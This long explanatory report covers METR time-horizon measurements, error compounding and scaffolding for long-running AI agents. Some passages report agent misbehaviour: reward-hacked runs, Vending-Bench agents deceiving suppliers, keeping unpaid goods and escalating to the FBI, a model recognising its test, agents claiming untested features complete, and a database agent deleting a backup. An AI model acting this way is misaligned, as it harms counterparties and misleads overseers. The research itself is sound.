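Such wide intervals are hard to avoid near the end of a task suite. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours, which is less than double 16 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. At these lengths, the horizon depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few tasks whose lengths are mostly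 estimates.

METR's modelling note shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on those tasks. When METR left them out, most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimization problems outside the suite.

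METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published no time horizons for some other strong models from that spring, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR says it can't measure every release and publishes only estimates it is confident in, so the missing estimates don't show that progress had stalled.

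The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide interval, but it can still be used to test the 2025 forecasts. The model came out a little over 11 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour on both suites. Doubling every 212 days from there, as in the seven-month trend, gives about 3 hours. Doubling every 104 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 alone but thought might be noise, gives about 10 hours. The corrected estimate was 12 hours, and the bottom of its interval was 5.3, so the seven-month trend was too slow for this period and the faster rate was much closer.

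### The November 2026 update

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

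*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Task length now doubles about every 3.6 months. The table compares this doubling time with the earlier estimates and converts each into growth per year.

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
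|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with old values before 2023 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | 3.6 months, about 110 days | 10 times |

Press accounts of the update give the original chart's doubling time as four months, but it was seven. Four months is closer to the later estimate for models since 2023. The new figure lies between the two fastest rates from January. It shows that growth stayed well above the long-run pace, but not that it accelerated again during 2026.

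If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from a working week of 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about seven and a half months, reaching the month during 2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was late 2029. The 2027 date assumes that growth does not slow and that the longer tasks measure the same thing as the shorter ones.

In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest measured horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought it would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

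She also questioned whether the measure still makes sense at such lengths. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide, though its parts still affect each other. A month of software work usually divides into pieces that different people can do at the same time. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the notation of the first section, the total work W grows much more than the longest chain D as projects get longer.

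If that is right, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might already be able to make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it, and for a six-month project that might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead of one person, which would come closer to the length of the chain.

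### The growth rate and the horizons themselves

In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), the LessWrong writer shash42 looked at the results behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon. The model succeeded at about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. But it failed all six samples between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. Those samples came mostly from cybersecurity contests. With so few tasks, a horizon can reflect a model's weakness in one subject as much as a limit on the length of task it can complete.

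Nguyen and Fithian addressed the curve itself. The flexible curve they used in place of METR's is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log2 t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α is the model's ability. The function f converts human time into difficulty and is the same for all 26 models in the analysis. A second version also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounted for a model's tendency to pass or fail a given task on every attempt. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were either all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

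Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by hiding a fifth of the task families (groups of similar tasks) at a time and predicting the results on them. Both versions of the new curves beat a simplified form of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 period, whose horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall in the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described in the first section. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

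The recent acceleration holds up, even though models crossed the easy stretch just when horizons began to double faster. The ability scores α, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so METR's figures had tracked the models' overall ability quite well. They were mainly wrong as measurements in minutes, which makes a statement such as "GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks" less informative than it sounds.

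Nguyen and Fithian also warned that the relation between human time and difficulty could bend again beyond the range of the data. A 60-hour task might be only slightly harder for a model than a 30-hour one, or it might be much harder. They wrote this in October 2026, when the longest tasks took about 30 hours, and they thought the suite would be difficult to extend. METR's longer tasks arrived the next month. The warning applies directly to the working-week horizons, and testing whether the relation holds would require refitting a curve like theirs with the new tasks.

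The human completion times are another source of error. METR treats the length of each task as known exactly, even when it comes from two or three attempts or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The confidence intervals for horizons became 14% wider, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

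Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. If all the human times are too long by a factor of c, every horizon is too long by the same factor. On the logarithmic scale, each point moves up by log2 c, and the slope stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and true growth would be faster than measured.

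METR's modelling note describes an error in the opposite direction. It estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks that appear longest are more likely to have times that are too high. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. ErnestScribbler, by contrast, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because people who give up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finish. There is no good reason to expect the two corrections to cancel out.

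Other reasonable curve shapes tested in the modelling note lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Most of these results stayed within the published intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

The 80% horizons are less certain. METR found that the alternative curves often raised them, sometimes doubling them. But Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long. In his view, METR's figure holds only for typical tasks. Some tasks are much harder than others that take people just as long, and these lower the overall success rate. A model that passes typical half-hour tasks 80% of the time may pass 80% of all tasks only when they are much shorter. Moss estimates that correcting for this would delay forecasts by no more than about a year, since a factor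 of ten is only 3.3 doublings.

Moss also argues that the data can't distinguish between growth curves, such as steady exponential growth and growth that keeps accelerating. METR says that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. That supports an exponential as a summary of the first six years, but neither METR's fit nor ErnestScribbler's result settles which curve the next few years will follow. Uncertainty in the human times barely changes the doubling time, but it ranges from 89 to 196 days depending on the year the line begins.

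### Cheating and realism

Reward hacking can distort horizons too, and longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to find a fault in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reward-hacked runs as successes instead of failures changed its horizon by half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the rate since 2023. Undetected cheating at that level would not create a trend this large, but it could easily change which of two competing models appears to be ahead.

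The most common objection to the chart is to what people infer from it. In *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, January 2026), Nathan Witkin complained that people share it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion depends on the tasks resembling ordinary work, and Kwa and colleagues had listed several ways they don't. A program scores every task, which rules out most work that needs a judgment about quality. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Little in the task environment changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result.

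METR's main reply is that growth was no slower on the messier tasks, and that horizons in other fields have also risen exponentially, though from different levels. This is good evidence about the growth rate on the kinds of tasks METR has tried, but weaker evidence about the level of ability in real work. METR itself reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google imply far shorter horizons than METR's trend.

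The open-ended tasks in the November update are more directly relevant to this objection. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, which takes these results from MIT Technology Review, also gives a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer at once. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to confirm.

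## Why small gains in reliability made runs much longer

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right is less than one percentage point more accurate than one that gets 99% right, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. If a single mistake ruins the job, the more accurate agent can finish jobs about ten times as long. This is one explanation of how time horizons could double every few months while scores on short questions rose slowly.

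### The compounding formula

Suppose a job has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that any wrong step ruins the job. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is:

P(success) = p^n

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of job that the agent finishes half the time:

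n50 = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Steps the agent gets right | Length it finishes half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

For small error rates, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that horizons can therefore grow exponentially while gains in accuracy shrink. Going from 69 steps to 138 requires half a percentage point more accuracy, and the next doubling requires a quarter of a point. On a benchmark of short questions, a model making gains this small would seem to have stopped improving.

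The formula doesn't explain why developers managed to keep halving the error rate. Each halving could have been harder than the last.

### When the agent can repair its errors

Few real jobs are so unforgiving. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the tests, see the failure and fix the line. Suppose it repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do lasting damage. Each step then ruins the job with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the formula becomes:

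n50 = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

With p at 99%, repairing half of the errors raises the length from 69 steps to 138, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 693. An agent that repairs nine in ten therefore gets as far as one that errs once in a thousand steps and repairs none. The repairs add few steps by comparison. If each takes ten, an error rate of 1% adds about 10% to the run's total steps.

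In practice, r depends on whether anything reveals the error. A failing test shows a coding mistake at once, while a wrong guess about what the customer wanted may stay hidden until the end. Newer models adapt to their mistakes much better than older ones, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found them still weak where the environment gave no clear feedback or where they had to seek out relevant information. Some of the growth in horizons probably came from better recovery, and that part should carry over less well to work without a verifier.

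### Execution with a ready-made plan

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). Shojaee and colleagues had reported in 2025 that reasoning models fail at longer versions of simple puzzles, and concluded that the models' reasoning was partly an illusion. Sinha and colleagues objected that the models evidently had the right plan, because they followed it for many steps before going wrong. To test execution alone, they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge.

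The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the correct totals are 12 and then 7.

The researchers first tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the overall accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% on each turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted clearly longer than smaller ones, although the prompt gave them all the same knowledge and plan.

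Accuracy on single turns also fell as the run went on, so p was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect, so the length of the text hardly affected their accuracy. But the more errors the history contained, the more errors these models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and after a string of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

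Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after one of only correct answers. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have pushed the models towards right answers rather than merely likely ones, and the software deleted their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn mostly afresh. Removing the history also helped models that didn't reason, but prompting those models to check their own answers did not completely fix the problem.

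A second experiment measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 got past six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

These counts overstate the length of the dependent chain, a weakness Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. A model can add numbers in any order, so it could sum 2,176 numbers in 12 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs. The version with one word per turn tests a long chain better, since the next word arrives only after the model has answered. Sinha and colleagues describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks offer many possible actions and often several good plans, and an agent can sometimes correct a mistake, which their scoring does not account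 for.

### Does failure have a half-life?

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied the compounding idea to METR's results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. In statistics, this chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, is the hazard rate. With a constant hazard, success declines with task length t in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

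P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the 50% time horizon. GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes implies a hazard of about 0.5% per minute of human work. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

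The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. With horizons doubling every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

At 80% reliability, the prediction is only roughly right. It gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the 15 that METR measured, but 44 minutes for GPT-5, for which METR measured 25.

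Repeated attempts at the same task are a harder test of whether a model has the same half-life on every task. If GPT-5 had a half-life of 137 minutes on every task, it would have a 63% chance of completing a 90-minute task and a 40% chance of completing a 3-hour one. In six independent attempts at each task in that range, it would pass every time or fail every time on no more than about 7% of the tasks. In METR's tests, it passed every attempt on about a third of these tasks and failed every attempt on about another third.

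An agent can produce that pattern if its half-life differs between kinds of task, but not if it has the same half-life on all of them. For example, if its half-life is 20 hours on one kind of task and 10 minutes on another, then on tasks that take a person two hours, it will succeed 93% of the time on the first kind and almost never on the second. Near GPT-5's horizon, success seems to have depended more on which task it was than on bad luck along the way.

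Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. When tasks have different constant hazards, the average hazard appears to decline over time, because most of the early failures occur on the difficult tasks, leaving the easier ones.

In February 2026 he dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. For every model k was below 1, mostly around 0.6, and for the people METR had timed it was 0.37. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore succeed more often than agents on very long tasks and less often on very short ones.

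Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves cannot show how the hazard changes within a task. If a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards would produce exactly the curve METR reports for it. Zhao estimates that 19 of the 20 models on METR's current suite meet this condition. Hazards that rise within each task could produce the same curve.

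Zhao used repeated runs to test whether the hazard, an agent's risk of failing in each minute, is constant. If it is, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a comparable two-hour task once, because both require two hours of work without failure. The curve for two successes out of two should therefore match the ordinary curve, shifted by one doubling of task length. For the strongest models, the median shift was only about half a doubling on METR's current suite and 0.4 on the original one. Taken at face value, this implies that the risk of failure grew faster than task length, the opposite of what Ord had inferred.

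On the current suite, the result disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks for which METR timed people. Even if it holds, it could be because errors build up during a task, or because longer tasks are harder for agents than you would expect from the extra time people need. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, much like the Elo rating of a chess opponent. Its model omits step-by-step failure but fits METR's data about as well as one that includes it. On this view, an agent fails a long task because the task is too hard for it, not because the task gives it more chances to make a mistake.

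These disagreements matter most at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data can't show which is right. The compounding formula works well for a long series of similar steps, like the running total, but METR's tasks don't follow that pattern.

### A million steps by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that lowers the error rate without changing the model itself. MAKER solved a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution themselves rarely succeed with more than five or six disks.

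MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The call contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The call leaves out the rest of the run, so old mistakes can't influence the model. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It throws away answers that are too long or have the wrong format, since these often come from confused reasoning.

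In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is:

P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, requiring a lead of three votes results in a wrong move about once in a billion steps, so the full run has a 99.9% chance of success. With a lead of two, that chance would be only 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer runs need only slightly more voting.

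The formula assumes that errors in separate calls are independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. Meyerson and colleagues then ran the whole puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before it answers. It finished without an error, though one move took 18 rounds.

Voting after every step is essential. When Sinha and colleagues had a model add up many numbers, taking a majority vote on only the final answer improved the results very little. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of steps per vote, because a longer answer is less likely to be correct throughout.

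MAKER's run of a million moves, each dependent on the one before, is little guide to how a system would handle work whose steps nobody knows in advance. The researchers supplied the winning strategy and decided what counted as a step. They say they did this to separate execution from insight, and they leave open how a system might work out a good set of steps by itself. An agent debugging a program has no list of steps to follow. It may have several sensible next moves, so its votes may be split, and if most of the calls share the same wrong idea about the cause of a fault, voting will select that idea. The position of 20 disks fits into a line or two, but the information a debugging agent needs for its next step seldom does.

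### How runs break down

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine by emailing suppliers, restocking the machine, setting prices and collecting the cash. Each of these tasks is easy on its own. An agent started with $500, paid $2 a day and had up to 2,000 messages, which usually meant about 25 million tokens of text. It could see the latest 30,000 tokens and save notes.

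Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. The agent tried to restock the machine on the morning an order was due, before the goods had arrived. A person could have waited or checked again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. OpenAI's o3-mini started writing its commands as ordinary text and made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, although in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash resumed selling after hundreds of useless messages.

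These agents made an error that was easy to repair, but their r in the formula was close to zero. A full memory does not seem to have been the cause. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a larger memory, it did worse.

A long history can make an agent less reliable even when it fits within the context window. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes tests of web agents that succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks. When the same tasks were placed inside a longer history of interaction, the success rate fell below 10%, although the relevant information was still there. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. Coding agents in long conversations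 also reread files they had already processed and repeated commands that had failed.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where such failures begin. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't count. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that an agent couldn't skip or by combining several tasks into one. Then they collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

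They found no single task length at which all agents began to fail. A robot agent that could reliably move one block might fail completely at three moves in a row, while web agents could handle a similar number of steps. In longer tasks, bad plans and forgotten requirements made up a larger share of the failures. One database agent, for example, deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data.

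A language model sorted the failures into seven types, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones on only 40 runs, so the exact shares are uncertain. Combining separate tasks also increases both the amount of work and how much the steps depend on each other. Still, HORIZON complements the running-total experiment, in which models made mistakes even with a perfect plan. When models have to plan for themselves, better execution alone won't let them finish a long job. Wang and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't be enough without better planning and memory.

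### Compaction and training on long tasks

Compaction addresses several of these problems. As the context window fills up, the scaffold has the model summarize the goal, the decisions so far, the state of the work and what remains. The run then continues from that summary, usually with the latest few messages attached. This frees space and removes failed commands and old mistakes, which can lead the model to make more errors if they stay in the context.

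Context-Folding, a method that Albayaydh and colleagues describe, shortens the agent's history one subtask at a time. The agent works on each subtask in a separate branch, and when it finishes, the scaffold replaces the branch with a short summary. After a search, for example, the main history contains the result but not the twenty pages the agent read to find it.

A model is also more likely to lose details the more times its history is summarized. If a detail has a 98% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving twenty is 0.98^20, or about 67%. An error in a summary can also be worse than one in the full history, because the evidence against it is gone. Scaffolds can reduce the loss of detail by keeping the original instructions word for word and saving important facts in files, although developers have removed some of these memory aids for newer models.

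Another approach is to train the model on long runs. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine-learning research from published papers. They collected thousands of example runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These were too long for their model's context window, so they cut each run into overlapping pieces and put the task and the agent's reading of the paper at the start of every piece. This taught the model to continue a run from the middle when it had the task but only part of the history.

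The researchers then used reinforcement learning. A full attempt could take 12 hours, which was too slow for training, so they stopped attempts after two hours at first, then four, then six. The table shows the results on PaperBench, a benchmark that scores attempts to reproduce research papers.

| Stage of training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training on long runs | 38.6 |
| After training on the split runs | 55.9 |
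| With reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Training on the split runs also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The extra turns would have meant little if the score had not also improved, particularly because the scaffold blocked the model from ending a task early. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had supplied the training examples, still scored higher, at 69.8.

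The reinforcement learning helped less on other kinds of work. It raised the number of solved problems from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a difficult set of command-line tasks, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a security benchmark. Most of what the model learned seems to have been specific to reproducing papers, though Liu and colleagues present these results as evidence that the skill generalizes.

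### Coherence in newer models

At least one later model seems to have largely avoided the meltdowns of early 2025. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lengthened the test to a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, added dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Agents again start with $500 and are scored on their final bank balance. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, plus or minus $1,074. The amounts aren't comparable with those from the first version, but such a narrow spread suggests that few runs, if any, collapsed in the first few weeks.

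Newer models did not always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while the older Claude Opus 5 made $11,182. The balance also depends on more than coherence, since all three new models deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, came twelfth. It identified the test and recalled details from the original *Vending-Bench* paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results. It treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as possible traps. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

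## Late 2025 and 2026: which scaffolding and instructions became unnecessary

Since late 2025, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the Claude 5 models, Anthropic engineers have repeatedly tested whether a model still needs parts of its scaffold by removing them and checking whether the results get worse. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that every part of a scaffold is based on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that a better model can make that assumption false.

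When a part is removed from the scaffold, something else may still do its job. Developers can train the model to do it, build a feature into a product that does it, or have software remind the model at the right moment. Users write less in all three cases, but the model works without outside help only in the first.

### Anthropic's scaffold for long coding jobs

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, described a scaffold with two agents for jobs too long for one context window. The first agent turned a detailed description of the program into a list of features. It also wrote a set-up script, started a progress log and saved a first version of the code, according to *TL;DR*, a summary of the post. The second agent built one feature at a time and left notes for the next agent.

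Each of these measures addressed a specific failure. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* explains that agents had tried to build everything at once and run out of context with the code half-finished. Later agents saw the existing code and wrongly concluded that the project was done. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

Sonnet 4.5, the model in this scaffold, also began to wrap up its work as it neared what it treated as the limit of its context window, a tendency Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. The scaffold therefore used context resets, which cleared the window and started a new agent with only a written handover.

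Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the habit. Anthropic removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with ordinary compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" by that point. Neither account explains whether Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 specifically against the habit or it went away as the model improved overall.

One of the company's engineers then built a scaffold of three agents around Opus 4.5. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product description, which users of the earlier scaffold had to write themselves. A generator wrote the program in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and failed any sprint that fell below a set standard. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished.

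The engineer tested it with a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Opus 4.5 on its own produced an editor that looked reasonable, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. With the full scaffold, the planner listed 16 features, and the resulting game was playable, although one wall was too high to jump over. The run with the scaffold cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison uses only one pair of runs, judged by the person who designed the scaffold, so the typical benefit could be quite different.

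When the engineer first tried to simplify this scaffold, they removed too much at once. The results got worse, and they couldn't tell which missing part was responsible. They then removed one part at a time, and by then they were using Opus 4.6.

| Support | Problem it addressed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 stopped early near its context limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
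| Detailed description written by the user | The agent needed a list of features to build | Replaced by the planner with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Earlier models lost track of large builds | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | Agents overrated their own work | Kept with Opus 4.6, but only at the end of the build |
| Planner | The generator built too few features | Kept with Opus 4.6 |

The simplified scaffold built a browser-based music production program from a one-line request in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without sprints. The evaluator still found that the record button did nothing and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

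The engineer concluded that the evaluator only added cost on jobs Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but still helped on jobs near the limit of the model's ability. A part of a scaffold can therefore be unnecessary for last year's jobs and useful again when people give the new model harder ones.

### Planning

Opus 4.6 could divide up the music program on its own, but it was worse at deciding how much to build. Without the planner, it started coding straight away and produced a program with fewer features. This may be because a one-line request doesn't specify how ambitious the program should be, rather than because the model lacked ability. The engineer had instructed the planner to aim high, so the planner also supplied a preference that the user had left out.

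A video game is a cleaner test because its goal is fixed. Earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even when their scaffolds gave them extra tools. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it reported that the model had finished the game using only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or data from inside the game. The game is old and widely documented, so Fable 5 may have already known much of the route, but it still had to keep track of its position and progress through a very long run.

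Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the successor model as able to run very long tasks with little guidance on method, especially when the goal is clear. The emphasis on a clear goal fits the experience with the planner. Models now need much less help ordering the steps than understanding what result the user wants.

### Memory

Software outside the model still supplies the agent's memory, as every scaffold from 2022 to 2024 did, but the model now decides more of what that memory contains. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, used to save facts for later sessions with a keyboard shortcut that added a note to a file called CLAUDE.md. In newer versions, Claude saves relevant notes by itself, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

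Models still have limited context windows, but users of Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service for long runs, no longer have to build their own storage outside the window. The service keeps a complete log of each run there. An agent can reread the log to recover details that compaction has dropped, such as what happened just before a particular action.

Stronger models can also benefit more from having a place to keep files. When Anthropic gave its models one while they played the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as that of the older Opus 4.8.

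In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reported a much less favorable result. They tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing that would take a human from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted every task three times with a ReAct loop and three times with a scaffold that added memory of earlier events, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

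Because long tasks often end in partial success, the researchers divided each task into three to six subtasks and gave each a weight w. An agent's score is the total weight of the subtasks it completed:

score = Σ w_i × (1 if subtask i is correct, otherwise 0)

In one bug-fix task, for example, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of database queries, and 0.20 each for preserving the data and passing the tests. An agent that finds the cause but fixes nothing would score 0.25. On the long tasks, the memory scaffold either lowered each of the ten models' scores or made no difference.

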